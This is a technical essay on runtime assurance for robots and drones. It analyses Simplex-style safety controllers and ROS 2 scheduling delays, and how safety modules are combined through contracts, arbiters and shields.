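Running the SC more often than required leaves some slack. P1a only requires the SC to run every Δ, but the declaration of the drone's SafeMotionPrimitive module sets its period to 60 milliseconds. The two waits then add up to 210 milliseconds, which leaves 90 of the 300 for the delays assumed to be zero in the model. A wall robot with these periods and the same 100-millisecond delay would overrun its horizon by only 10 milliseconds and touch the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

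### The stress test

Desai and colleagues tested the complete drone software in the Gazebo simulator, with the real PX4 firmware in the loop. The drone visited randomly generated points in the simulated city for 104 hours, flying about 1,505 kilometres at an average of 4 m/s. The ACs were in control for more than 96% of the time. The team recorded 109 disengagements, which it defines as cases where an SC took over and avoided a potential failure, and 34 crashes, or about one every three hours.

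The team reports that in all 34 crashes, the DM switched but the SC did not run in time for the drone to recover. The paper does not state how late the SC was, or whether the 109 disengagements include the 34 crashes. If they do, the protected software failed in 31% of dangerous situations. If they don't, it failed in 34 of 143, or 24%. The test also had no matching run with the ACs alone, so it does not show how many crashes the unprotected drone would have had.

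The crashes do not contradict Theorem 3.1, which covers only modules that meet P1a. A module whose SC runs late does not meet it, whatever periods its source code declares. However, the theorem gives no way to find out whether a module will meet P1a on a given computer. The SOTER compiler checks that a module is well-formed before it generates code. It can compare the declared periods as part of that check, but it can't check whether the operating system will run the code at those periods.

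The generated code relied on ordinary operating-system timers. Such a timer makes a program ready to run at a certain time, but the operating system decides when the program gets the processor, and general-purpose systems aim for good average performance. SOTER also protects the robot from any command the AC might issue, but it doesn't stop the AC from using up the processor. The AC keeps running after a switch, so a demanding planner or neural network can compete with the SC for processor time when the robot depends on the SC.

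Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they leave trying it to future work. A 2021 benchmark by Barut and colleagues, covered in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives this some support. Under heavy load, ROS 2 message latency kept growing on standard Linux but stayed within bounds on Linux with the PREEMPT_RT patch, which makes the kernel more responsive to urgent work. Those are measured bounds from one benchmark, though, and a real-time kernel only helps if the urgent program is the one waiting for the processor, which in ROS 2 depends on a second scheduler.

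### How ROS 2 decides what runs next

A ROS 2 node does its work in callbacks, functions that run when a timer expires or a message arrives. A component called the executor picks the next callback. The operating system schedules the executor's thread but has no information about which callbacks are waiting inside it. Even if a real-time kernel runs that thread immediately, the executor may therefore process a log message while a more urgent callback waits.

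At a polling point, the default executor collects the callbacks that are ready into a "wait set". It then runs them one at a time, each to completion, starting with timers, then subscriptions, then services. Within each type, it follows the order in which the program registered them. The executor looks for new work only when the wait set is empty.

Classical real-time scheduling theory assumes that a job joins the queue as soon as it is due and that the scheduler chooses the most urgent job each time the processor becomes free. The default executor violates both assumptions. An urgent callback that becomes ready just after a polling point waits until every callback in the current round has run, however unimportant. The wait set also holds at most one instance of each callback, so if a timer expires three times during a long round, its callback runs only once.

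Suppose the SC is a timer callback with a period of 60 milliseconds and shares an executor with an image-processing callback that takes 200 milliseconds. The SC runs at time zero. An image arrives, and at 5 milliseconds the executor starts to process it. The SC falls due at 60, 120 and 180 milliseconds, but the executor can't interrupt the image callback, even though timers have the highest priority. At 205 milliseconds it polls again, runs the SC once instead of three times, and sets the timer's next activation to 240. The SC has gone 205 milliseconds without running, although P1a allows only 150.

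ROS 2 also has a multi-threaded executor, which can run callbacks in parallel. By default, however, all callbacks of a node belong to one "mutually exclusive" group, and the executor runs only one of them at a time. Adding threads therefore does not let an AC and SC in the same node run in parallel. This executor can also starve a callback, meaning that it never runs. If a group is busy, the executor may refresh the wait set and keep choosing higher-priority callbacks from the same group. Teper and colleagues discovered this after other researchers had published two timing analyses of the multi-threaded executor that did not cover the case.

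These rules also change between releases. Casini and colleagues describe the behaviour from Foxy (2020) to Iron. Before Foxy, timers did not have to wait for a polling point. In the later Jazzy release, developers have moved towards running the wait set in order of arrival, but as of January 2026 it was uncertain whether that would last. A team that upgrades ROS 2 may have to redo its timing analysis even if its own code is unchanged.

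### What analysis can bound

Response-time analysis calculates the longest time a callback can take from when it is due until it finishes. Its inputs are the worst-case execution time of each callback, the greatest number of times each can become ready in any interval, and the least processor time the executor will receive. Researchers have published such analyses for the default executor since 2019. The bounds are valid if the inputs are right, but they include those long rounds.

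In *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling*, Teper, Bell and colleagues (2024) instead changed the executor to fit the theory. They started from the events executor, which joined ROS 2 in 2023. It has no wait set and keeps ready callbacks in a queue. By default, the queue is first come, first served, so an SC still waits behind everything that arrived earlier. They replaced it with a queue sorted by priority. They also separated the release of timers from their execution and gave the thread that releases them a higher priority.

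With these changes, a textbook formula applies. The response time of a callback is at most the smallest *t* that satisfies

*t* ≥ *C* + *B* + Σ ⌈*t*/*T*ᵢ⌉ *C*ᵢ

*C* is the callback's worst-case execution time, and *B* is the worst-case execution time of the longest lower-priority callback. The sum covers all higher-priority callbacks, each with period *T*ᵢ and execution time *C*ᵢ.

The team tested this on one core of a Raspberry Pi, using seven timers to represent four cameras, two LiDARs and a motion sensor. At 90% load, the motion sensor's callback took 1 millisecond every 30 milliseconds, and each camera's took 16 every 84. Releasing timers added 0.84 milliseconds to each callback. The motion sensor had the highest priority, so in the worst case it waited for one camera callback, and its response-time bound was 1.84 + 16.84, or about 18.7 milliseconds. The cameras' bound was 83.66 milliseconds,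 just under their 84-millisecond period. In five-minute runs, the default executor and the unmodified events executor repeatedly skipped jobs, up to 10% in some cases. The modified executor skipped none and stayed within its bounds.

For an SC, *B* matters most because the modified executor still cannot interrupt a callback. If the SC shares the executor with the 200-millisecond image callback, the bound exceeds 200 milliseconds even if the SC has the highest priority. The SC needs its own thread so that the operating system can interrupt the image processing to run it.

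Linux can then reserve processor time for that thread. Under its SCHED_DEADLINE policy, a thread declares a runtime, a period and a deadline, for example 5 milliseconds of processor time in every 20. The analysis can therefore assume a minimum supply of processor time, however busy the AC is. Casini and colleagues describe an executor by Wilson and colleagues that runs every callback in its own thread under SCHED_DEADLINE. Its public code targets Foxy, a ROS 2 release from 2020. Many other research executors are also kept in repositories separate from ROS 2, and Casini and colleagues end their survey by calling for agreement on a design that can be added to the main version.

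Teper and colleagues also use a simple bound on the delay through a chain of periodic callbacks, in which each callback works on the latest output of the one before. The bound is the sum of every callback's period and worst-case response time. The drone's DM has a period of 150 milliseconds and its SC has a period of 60. If a state estimator runs every 20 milliseconds and takes at most 10, these add up to 240 milliseconds. That leaves 60 milliseconds of the delay budget for the response times of the DM and the SC, message delivery and the motors.

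Delivery time is the hardest of these to determine. ROS 2 passes messages to the Data Distribution Service, which has its own threads. In synchronous mode, the publishing callback waits until the message has been sent. In asynchronous mode, the callback passes the message to another thread and continues, and the message is sent when that thread runs. If the thread has a low priority, it can delay the SC's most urgent command. Researchers have derived bounds for particular implementations and settings, mainly for Fast DDS, but several published response-time analyses omit delivery. Every extra hop adds to the total, including those through the proxy nodes that tools such as ROSMonitoring use to intercept commands.

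All of these formulas also have a weakness in that they treat execution times as known. This is reasonable for an SC with a few lines of arithmetic, but much less reasonable for anything that needs a graphics processor, because ROS 2 does not manage access to the processor and one program's work on it can block another's.

Teams can still measure delays that they cannot bound. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (Bédard, Lajoie and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that follows messages between nodes, including across computers, and shows what each executor was doing at the time. Developers can use it without rewriting their nodes, though they may need to add short annotations where a node stores messages before acting on them. If the computers' clocks disagree, developers need to synchronise the records first. A trace can prove that a time budget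 is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the worst case may not have occurred during recording.

### Sampling limits from a machine-checked proof

NASA's formal framework for Simplex includes one of these delays, the wait between samples, in the proof. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, applies the framework to three examples with unmanned aircraft. It uses Plaidypvs, a tool for proving properties of programs that mix discrete steps with continuous motion, built on the PVS theorem prover. The monitor tests its switching condition at least every τ seconds. Between tests, the AC can do anything within stated speed limits.

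To prove such a system safe, the engineer must first show that it is safe at the start. The engineer must also show that if the AC runs for up to τ after a passed test, the system stays safe and either passes the next test or satisfies a handover condition. Finally, the engineer must show that the SC keeps the system safe from any state that satisfies the handover condition.

In one example, a drone follows another and must stay more than a distance *D* behind it. Both fly at speeds between *V*min and *V*max, and the SC slows the follower to *V*min at a rate *A*. While working on the proof, the team found that they had to require τ ≤ (*V*max − *V*min)/*A*, which is the time the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. If the two speeds differ by 2 m/s and the follower brakes at 4 m/s², the monitor must sample at least every half second. The team presents the discovery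 of this unwritten sensor requirement as a practical benefit of formal proof.

The switching distance printed in the paper casts some doubt on this limit. With *W* for the difference in speed, it simplifies to *D* + *W*²/2*A* − *A*τ²/2, which shrinks as the samples get further apart. With the numbers above and τ = 0.3 s, the AC could stay in control until the gap is 0.32 metres more than *D*, yet the follower can close 0.6 metres before the next sample. PVS checked the project's own files and not the typeset formula, so this is probably a misprint. A distance of *D* + *W*τ + *W*²/2*A* would cover both the wait and the braking. With that distance, a slow monitor would only require more room (1.1 metres beyond *D* in this case), and τ would need no upper limit. The published limit is exactly the value of τ at which the printed distance falls to *D*, so it may be largely an artifact of the formula.

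The second example has no such problem. Two aircraft approach each other head-on, and the SC moves one of them sideways with acceleration *A* until they are *D* apart. This takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds, so the monitor must switch while they are more than *D* + 2*V*max(τ + √(2*D*/*A*)) apart. If *D* is 10 metres, *A* is 5 m/s² and each aircraft flies at up to 15 m/s, moving aside takes 2 seconds. A monitor that samples ten times a second must then switch before the aircraft are within 73 metres of each other, and one that samples once a second must switch before they are within 100 metres. The proof also requires τ to be less than the 2 seconds that the manoeuvre takes.

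The last example keeps a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular area. A warning ring surrounds the region where the AC may fly, and the SC turns the aircraft back when it enters the ring. The ring must be wide enough for the aircraft's largest turning circle plus the distance it can fly in τ. At 30 m/s, one second between samples adds 30 metres to the ring's width.

In all three models, the SC takes over the instant the monitor detects a problem, with no delay for computation, message delivery or waiting for the SC's turn. For a robot with a periodic SC, τ should therefore be the full response time, not just the sensor's sampling interval.

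### A separate machine for the safe controller

Reserving processor time limits how far the AC can delay the SC. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) goes further and separates the two with a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. One machine runs the neural network under Linux. The other runs the monitor and the SC, and handles the motors and safety-critical sensors. Each has its own processor cores and memory, and they exchange data through small shared buffers. The neural network's commands can reach the motors only through the safe machine. Three of the researchers have ties to Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor.

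One experiment tested this on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that balances at the end of a rotating arm. The safe machine used a real-time operating system to run the monitor every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds. The index was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the SC was known to recover. The monitor switched to the SC when the index reached 1 and gave control back when it fell below 0.1.

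In 10,000 measurements, calculating the index never took more than 0.4 microseconds, and no other step on the safe machine took more than 4 microseconds. The round trip through the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, leaving as little as 0.02 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond period. If the network is late, the monitor detects that its buffer holds no fresh command and uses the SC. Nesti and colleagues do not report a switching time, but the periods imply a wait of up to about 6 milliseconds, 2 for the monitor and 4 for the control task, compared with a few microseconds of computing.

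Nesti and colleagues' monitor tests only the current state and lacks the look-ahead that SOTER's theorem depends on, so one bad command could carry the pole out of the recoverable region before the next test. They acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next state, but they left the prediction out because time and memory were limited and their estimate of the region was conservative. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

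Their second robot was a four-wheeled rover driving through corridors, with ROS 2 on both virtual machines. The safe machine ran a stripped-down Ubuntu Linux this time instead of a real-time system. The LiDAR delivers ten scans a second, so everything runs every 100 milliseconds. As the rover nears an obstacle, the safe machine limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a human confirms that it may continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within the 100-millisecond scan period. At its top speed of about 3 m/s, the rover travels 30 centimetres in that time, before it starts to brake. The team chose the distance at which each step begins by experiment, because the wheels slip on the corridor floor.

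Passing data between the virtual machines and back took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of 10,000 trials. The safe node's whole cycle, including the wait for the neural network, stayed under 100 milliseconds in all 3,000 measured runs. Isolation therefore added little delay in these tests, but the measurements do not guarantee a worst-case time. The team also simulated an attack in which an outsider doubled the speeds that the neural network requested, and the speed limits near the walls contained it. They did not report an attack that tried to overload the processor, which would have tested the isolation itself.

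### Permissions that expire

The check for fresh commands catches a stalled AC but not a stalled monitor. In SOTER, the flag that enables the AC keeps its value until the DM changes it, so if the DM crashes while the AC is in charge, the AC stays in charge permanently with no monitoring.

A lease reverses that default. The DM gives the AC permission for a limited time and renews it after each test the AC passes. A small, separate piece of software next to the motors checks the expiry time. If the DM sends no renewal before then, this software switches to the safe mode by rejecting the AC's commands and passing on the SC's. The argument from SOTER's proof still applies, as long as the lease expires early enough for the SC to act before the horizon ends.

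With the drone's periods, a lease could last 200 milliseconds from the sensor measurement. The DM tests every 150 milliseconds, so the age of the data, the DM's computation and the delivery of the renewal can together take up to 50 milliseconds without the lease lapsing by mistake. If the DM stops running, the lease ends after 200 milliseconds and the SC runs within another 60. That leaves 40 of the 300 milliseconds for the SC's computation and the motors' response. A shorter lease would leave more time for recovery but would trigger more false alarms.

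The lease has to run from the time of the measurement, not from when the renewal arrives. Otherwise, a renewal that spends 100 milliseconds in a network queue would extend the permission by 100 milliseconds when the DM's information is already out of date. The renewal should therefore include its expiry time, and if the DM and the motors are on different computers, their clocks have to agree. The DM also must not renew a lease based on old data. If a sensor freezes and the DM keeps renewing the lease based on its last reading, the lease will never lapse.

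A lease would not have prevented the 34 crashes in SOTER's stress test. The decision module had already switched to the safe controller, which ran late, and an expired lease would have handed control to that same controller. To cover this case, the motor controller needs a last response that it can carry out by itself. A ground robot can apply its brakes, but a drone falls if its motors stop, so it needs at least a basic landing routine on hardware that the rest of the software cannot delay.

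## Combining several assurance modules

The patrol drone's software contains three RTA modules. The planner module sends its plan to the battery module, which passes either that plan or a landing plan to the module for the motion primitives. Desai and colleagues prove that if each module is well-formed, all three guarantees hold together. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that each module is already safe in any surroundings. Many useful safety rules do not meet this assumption. For example, a battery reserve helps only if the rest of the robot heads for the charger when the battery module signals it to.

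### Theorem 4.1

SOTER lets a programmer combine modules as long as no node belongs to more than one module and no two modules publish on the same topic. Inputs are unrestricted, so modules can read the same sensors and each other's outputs. When well-formed modules are combined this way, the invariants of all the modules hold at the same time (Theorem 4.1).

The proof relies on how SOTER defines reachable sets. Condition P2a requires the SC to keep the robot in the safe set forever, whatever the other modules do. Desai and colleagues assume a completely non-deterministic context, in which the other modules may publish any value at any time. Connecting a real module only narrows this behaviour, so each module's own proof already covers every run of the combined system. The outputs must be disjoint because each module's proof assumes that no other module can overwrite its commands.

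This makes the proofs reusable. A team can replace the planner module without repeating the proof for the motion primitives, because that proof doesn't rely on any facts about the planner.

### The cost of assuming nothing about the neighbours

Suppose separate modules control the wall robot's speed and steering. The speed module can't rely on the steering module to keep the robot parallel to the walls of a corridor, so if the robot can turn quickly, the speed module has to treat the nearest wall in any direction as the wall ahead. At 2 m/s with Δ = 0.15 s, the robot needs 1.535 metres of clearance on every side. The middle of a three-metre-wide corridor is only 1.5 metres from the walls, so the AC could never drive at that speed there.

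The drone's modules have the same difficulty in different forms. The motion primitives can't assume that the plan is free of collisions, so their SC has to avoid a building even if the planner puts a waypoint inside it. If the SC can do this, the drone avoids obstacles with or without the planner module, which then mainly helps the drone reach its destination. The planner's guarantee would matter for safety if the motion primitives only had to keep the drone close to the planned path. But no SC could then meet P2a, because in arbitrary surroundings the path may suddenly jump to the other side of the city.

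The planner module's safety rule concerns the plan it publishes, and an AC that may publish anything can publish a colliding plan immediately. The DM's test, taken literally, therefore fails in every state, so no safer set can satisfy P3 and the AC never gets control. A planner needs a test that checks each plan before releasing it, as in Sha's example of the two sorting programs. Desai and colleagues report that they wrapped a planner with injected bugs in an RTA module, but they do not give the test that its DM used.

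The battery module is the most serious case. When the charge runs low, its SC sends a landing plan to the motion primitives, whose AC is unverified. If that AC hovers far from any obstacle instead of landing, the motion primitives' DM does not intervene. The battery module has already used its only remedy, so the drone hovers until the battery runs out and it falls. This does not contradict Theorem 4.1, which applies only to well-formed modules. The battery module is not well-formed because its SC cannot keep the drone safe in arbitrary surroundings.

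To close this gap, the motion primitives would have to switch to their SC whenever the battery module switches to its own, and their SC would have to follow the landing plan within a known energy budget. This is coordinated switching, in which a switch in one module forces a switch in another. Desai and colleagues describe the need for it in their conclusion and leave it to future work.

### Three monitors and one plan executor

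A later version of SOTER goes outside the theorem altogether. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, describe a delivery task in which two small wheeled robots visit random points on a grid. On each robot, a node called the plan executor drives from one waypoint to the next. A single DM runs three monitors, each with its own SC:

| Rank | Monitor | What its SC does |
| --- | --- | --- |
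| 1 | Collision with the other robot | One robot waits until the other has reached its destination |
| 2 | Geofence (leaving the 5 × 5 grid) | Skips to the next destination |
| 3 | Battery | Drives to the robot's charging station |

All three SCs control the same plan executor, so their outputs overlap and Theorem 4.1 does not cover them. If more than one monitor detects danger, the DM uses the SC of the highest-ranked one. The programmers ranked the monitors by hand, and Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that combining the monitors' decisions is still a manual step.

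Suppose a robot is 10 metres from its charger. It drives at 0.2 m/s and uses 0.1% of its charge per second while driving and 0.04% while standing, because its computer and sensors stay on. The trip to the charger takes 50 seconds and uses 5% of the charge, so the battery monitor reports danger at 6%, which leaves a margin of 1%. At the same moment, the collision monitor reports danger because another robot is heading for the same point. The collision monitor has priority, so the robot waits. After 25 seconds the margin is gone. If the wait lasts a minute, the robot has 3.6% left, drives for 36 seconds and stops 2.8 metres short of the charger.

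Both monitors worked correctly, and each SC would have been safe on its own. The robot would have stopped short even if the charger lay behind it with a clear path, because the ranking depends only on which monitors report danger, not on what each SC would do about it. In that case, putting the battery first would have solved both problems. But if the way to the charger leads through the point that the other robot is approaching, neither order is safe, because putting the battery first could cause the collision.

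A ranking preserves one guarantee, that of the top-ranked module. Everything below that module, including the other two SCs, counts as one large AC. SOTER's theorem for a single module allows any AC, so collision avoidance remains proved if the collision module is well-formed. A lower-ranked rule is only safe if every SC above it also obeys that rule. Waiting keeps a robot inside the fence but drains its battery. The geofence's SC can also endanger the battery by sending a robot with little charge to another destination.

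The example has a simple solution if the other robot is guaranteed to clear the point within 60 seconds. Waiting that long uses 2.4% of the battery, so the battery monitor can act at 8.4% instead of 6% and keep the same margin. A robot that may have to wait twice needs another 2.4%. The new threshold depends on the other robot's guarantee, so the proof needs a way to use that guarantee.

### Contracts between components

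Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) presented such a method in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, a year before SOTER. The method gives each component an assume-guarantee contract, which lists the component's inputs and outputs, what it assumes about its surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A component may therefore depend on its neighbours, as long as somebody proves that they provide what it assumes.

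A component in this architecture has state variables, inputs, outputs and update functions. Each function runs at its own period, a whole number of ticks of a global clock. Combining a slow component with a fast one produces a component with two periods, which Phan and colleagues call multi-rate. Components communicate through shared variables, and a new value is available to all readers at once. If two components run on the same tick, the designer has to specify which goes first. If each also uses the other's output, the first receives the second's output one tick late, which prevents a circular definition. In this model, as in SOTER's, computation takes no time.

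The proofs use statements of the form ⟨*p*⟩ *M* [*s*] ⟨*q*⟩. This means that if *p* holds at the start of an update period, component *M* ensures *q* until the end of the period, *s* ticks later. A single rule combines two components:

- If ⟨*p*⟩ *M*₁ [*s*₁] ⟨*q*⟩, so that *M*₁ ensures *q* as long as it can assume *p*,
- and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ [*s*₂] ⟨*p*⟩, so that *M*₂ ensures *p* without assuming anything,
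- then ⟨true⟩ (*M*₁ ∥ *M*₂) [*s*₁] ⟨*q*⟩, so that the two together ensure *q* without assuming anything.

Repeating the argument for every period shows that *q* holds throughout the run. SOTER's theorem corresponds to the special case in which *p* is always "true".

Under this rule, *M*₁ relies on *M*₂, but *M*₂ does not rely on *M*₁. Phan and colleagues note that designers can also use symmetric rules, in which each side relies on the other. Symmetric rules need care. If each delivery robot guarantees only that it will move after the other has moved, both can satisfy their contracts by never moving.

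Each component can contain its own Simplex instance. The DM switches to the SC when the AC might break the component's guarantee in the next decision period. It may use the contract's assumption to check this. The instances can be in series, in parallel or nested, where one instance serves as the AC of another.

Some guarantees require two modules to switch together. Suppose *M*₂ guarantees that the trip back stays within budget if *M*₁ is using its SC. While *M*₁ uses its AC, this guarantee does not constrain *M*₂. When *M*₁ switches to its SC, the guarantee applies, and if only *M*₂'s SC can keep within the budget, *M*₂ has to switch at the same moment. Phan and colleagues implement this with a direct signal from one DM to the other.

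A single global DM could do the same job without contracts. With *n* Simplex instances, each using its AC or its SC, there are 2^*n* configurations, or 1,024 for ten instances. For each configuration, engineers would need to compute the states from which the entire robot can stay safe indefinitely. At every decision, the global DM would check whether the current configuration remains safe for one more period and ends in a recoverable state. If not, it would search for a configuration that does. Contracts avoid this computation because engineers derive each switching rule from one component and its assumptions.

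In exchange, the designer has to find the right contracts. The architecture requires the system to be safe when every component uses its SC, since all of them may have to switch. It doesn't include a method for choosing the guarantee each component should give to achieve this, and Phan and colleagues list a design process for that as future work.

### The Quickbot rover

Phan and colleagues apply the method to Quickbot, a small two-wheeled rover from an online robotics course. It has to visit a list of targets without hitting anything or running out of power. It has no map and learns where a power station is only by passing within 10 centimetres of it. The rover's software has three components:

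| Component | Period | AC | SC | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission planning | 0.2 s | Picks the next target | Picks the last power station the rover passed | The charge always exceeds what the trip back to that station needs |
| Navigation | 0.1 s | Drives to the target | Retraces the recorded path to the station | No collisions; in recharge mode, the trip back uses at most (1 + ε) times the energy of the trip out |
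| Inner loop and plant | 0.05 s | (no Simplex instance) | (no Simplex instance) | The physical assumptions about the rover hold |

Navigation's AC is itself a Simplex instance, which stops the rover before it hits an obstacle. Both rules still hold in this nested case because the outer SC also satisfies the inner rule. It takes the rover back along a path it has already driven without a collision, so the path is free of stationary obstacles. The delivery robot's waiting SC does not similarly satisfy the battery rule.

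The mission planner's DM switches to recharge mode when the battery charge *B* satisfies

*B* ≤ *E*_MP + *E*_180 + *BE*_MP + (1 + ε) *FE*

The right-hand side adds up what the rover would need if it went on for one more period and then turned back:

- *E*_MP = 2.032 units, the most that any controller can use in one 0.2-second period
- *E*_180 = 1.524 units, to turn around on the spot
- *BE*_MP = 2.032 units, to get back to where the rover is now
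- (1 + ε) *FE*, to return from there to the station, where *FE* is the energy used since the rover passed it

Phan and colleagues set ε to zero, so the rover turns back when its charge is no more than *FE* + 5.588 units, out of a full charge of 100. The proof uses the same sum. If the rover has more charge than this and continues, it uses at most 2.032 units by the next decision, and the remaining charge still exceeds the energy needed to turn round, return to its present position and go on to the station. The last term of the inequality links the first two contracts, because the mission planner gets the energy needed for the way back only from navigation's guarantee.

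In the reported run, the rover passed a power station, reached its first target and set off for the second. Recharge mode began at 29.07 units, and the rover retraced its path to the station, arriving with 0.07 units left. After recharging, it took a different route to the second target. When it turned back, another station was about 0.6 metres away in a straight line, but the rover had not discovered it.

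Phan and colleagues take the 0.07 as a sign that the switching condition is tight. Their figures also suggest that the run came close to the worst case. Turning and driving back used 29.00 units. If the turn took the budgeted 1.524, the drive back took 27.48, as had the drive out. The threshold at that point was therefore about 33.06, and the charge was already 4 units below it when the DM acted. This can happen because the DM only checks every 0.2 seconds. Between checks, the charge falls while the cost of returning rises, so the margin shrinks by up to 4.064 units per period. The rover must have used almost the maximum in its last period before the switch, which in this power model means turning very hard. Driving straight at full speed uses only about 1.48 units per period and would have left at least 1.1 units on arrival.

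The run was a Matlab simulation with generous assumptions. The rover can instantly stop or reach any permitted speed and turning rate. Actuation and position estimates contain no errors, so ε could be zero. If the way back had taken 0.3% more energy than the way out, the rover would have stopped before reaching the station. The inequality can account for such errors if engineers know their size. With ε = 0.05, for example, the threshold in this run would have been 1.4 units higher.

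The contracts would also have to account for other errors. The proof that the return trip uses no more energy than the outward trip assumes that power depends only on wheel speed, but a rover that has driven down a ramp needs more energy to climb back up. In the model, the signal between the two DMs also arrives instantly. If it reached navigation 0.1 seconds late, the rover could use 1.016 units driving on and the same again coming back, far more than the 0.07 it had left. Phan and colleagues also do not prove the third component's contract. They assume its guarantee, which is the list of physical assumptions.

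In another version, the rover has to visit all the targets before a deadline. The mission planner's AC may add its own waypoints, while its SC visits the remaining targets in order. Navigation guarantees an upper limit on the travel time between any two points whenever the mission planner's SC is in control. The AC may stay in control as long as the SC could still meet the deadline from anywhere the rover might be one period later.

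This version assumes that the rover has a map of the obstacles and enough charge for the whole mission, which keeps the two case studies separate. A rover with both rules would need a mission planner that has it recharge in time and still meet the deadline, and the two SCs that Phan and colleagues designed would send it to different places. Contracts expose this kind of conflict, because neither SC alone can satisfy the component's guarantee, but the designer still has to find a controller that can.

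### One arbiter for many recoveries

NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center built its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) for aircraft with many such conflicts. EVAA uses a single switch for several monitors and recoveries. Each monitor handles one threat, such as the ground, other aircraft or airspace boundaries.

Hook and Skoog explain in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that the team used several simple monitors because they are more robust and easier to verify than one complex monitor. But this design needs a switch with many positions and rules for setting it.

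An arbiter that NASA calls the Moral Compass applies those rules. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the arbiter gives control to the task with the highest consequence. Protecting people comes first, then protecting property, then the mission. An unpiloted aircraft may therefore have to be sacrificed to avoid hitting one with people on board. In Hook and Skoog's diagram, the monitors send the arbiter a manoeuvre and its consequence. The programmer therefore ranks kinds of harm, whereas the delivery robots' programmers had to rank the monitors.

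The first phase tested how the monitors interact without being integrated. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* dates the first flight tests to May 2017 and shows one in which the monitors conflicted. The aircraft was following waypoints near a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, and control passed between the waypoint follower, the geofence and the ground-collision system. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that testing of a later phase moved from aircraft to simulators during the Covid-19 lockdown.

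A later diagram by Skoog lists "non-viable maneuvers" among the arbiter's functions. This suggests that a monitor can rule out a manoeuvre as well as request one. If the collision monitor ruled out only driving forward, the delivery robot with a clear path behind it could still leave for its charger.

EVAA has a second switch for emergencies such as a forced landing, when the aircraft's own systems have degraded. The safety monitors keep working, so an aircraft gliding to an emergency landing can still avoid a hill.

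This design makes each monitor easier to certify and the choice between harms explicit. The sources report flight and simulator tests of the interactions but contain no counterpart to Theorem 4.1. Always responding to the gravest threat does not guarantee that the aircraft will survive the others. For example, a climb away from terrain may put the aircraft in the path of another. The arbiter would then give priority to the air-collision monitor, but by that time no manoeuvre may remain that avoids both the terrain and the other aircraft.

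### Finding conflicts before they happen

To rule out such dead ends, engineers have to consider all the rules together. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that must keep a minimum distance from another and must not run out of fuel. Their fallback places it on an orbit that circles the other craft at a safe distance without thrust, and therefore without using fuel. One SC can thus satisfy both rules, provided the spacecraft has enough fuel to reach that orbit.

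Many robots have no such convenient fallback, but software can search for the dead ends. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies shields, which let an AC's command through if it is safe and otherwise replace it. For each safety rule, the method first computes the most permissive controller, which allows every command after which the robot can still obey that rule forever. To combine two rules, it keeps only the commands that both controllers allow.

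Sometimes no command satisfies every rule. Corsi and colleagues show this with a small system that has two possible commands. From one of its states, the first command leads to a state that only the first rule allows, and the second leads to a state that only the second rule allows. Each controller therefore has a safe command, but no command is safe for both. The delivery robot faces this problem when it has just enough charge to reach its charger and the other robot is in the way. Waiting to avoid a collision would leave it without enough charge to get there.

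The algorithm fixes this by treating such a state as unsafe, although it breaks neither rule yet. It removes the state, then every command that might lead to it, then any state that has now lost its last command, and so on until nothing changes. Corsi and colleagues prove that the controllers that obey both rules forever are exactly those that choose among the shared commands and never get stuck, so starting from the two separate controllers excludes no controller that obeys both rules. If the other robot always clears the point within 60 seconds in the model, the algorithm would raise the delivery robot's battery threshold automatically. If the other robot can stay there forever in the model, no reserve is large enough, and the delivery robot must avoid any place where the other one could cut it off from its charger.

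This approach also avoids the need for a separate controller for every combination of obstacles, the number of which grows exponentially. With 20 possible obstacles, a robot might meet over a million combinations. Corsi and colleagues compute 20 controllers in advance and combine the relevant ones while the robot is moving. In their navigation experiments, computing the controllers took minutes. Each update while the robot was moving took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. The robot never violated its safety rules in these experiments.

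The robot may also discover an obstacle when it is already in a state from which the new shield cannot keep it safe. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything beyond the sensors' range as unsafe. The robot always has a way to remain inside the area it can see, and it keeps its old shield until it finds a new one that covers its current state. The proof assumes that obstacles stand still.

The method gives up some of the modularity that made SOTER's theorem attractive, because removing dead ends requires a single model with every variable that any rule mentions. For the two delivery robots, that means at least five variables: two coordinates for each robot and one battery charge. Dividing each of the five into 100 steps gives 10 billion cells, though compact data structures can often avoid storing them one by one. The grid is also an approximation, so the algorithm may fail to find a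 controller that exists. Updates that take seconds would be too slow for a DM that has to act every 150 milliseconds, unless the old shield can protect the robot in the meantime.

Control engineers face the same conflict with control barrier functions. Each function assigns every state a number that is negative when the state breaks a safety rule. A filter then permits only commands that keep the number at zero or above. Each rule adds its own limit on the command. If a robot has a wall ahead and a forklift approaching from behind, one rule may require it to brake at 1 m/s² or harder while the other requires it to accelerate at 1 m/s² or more, so it can't obey both.

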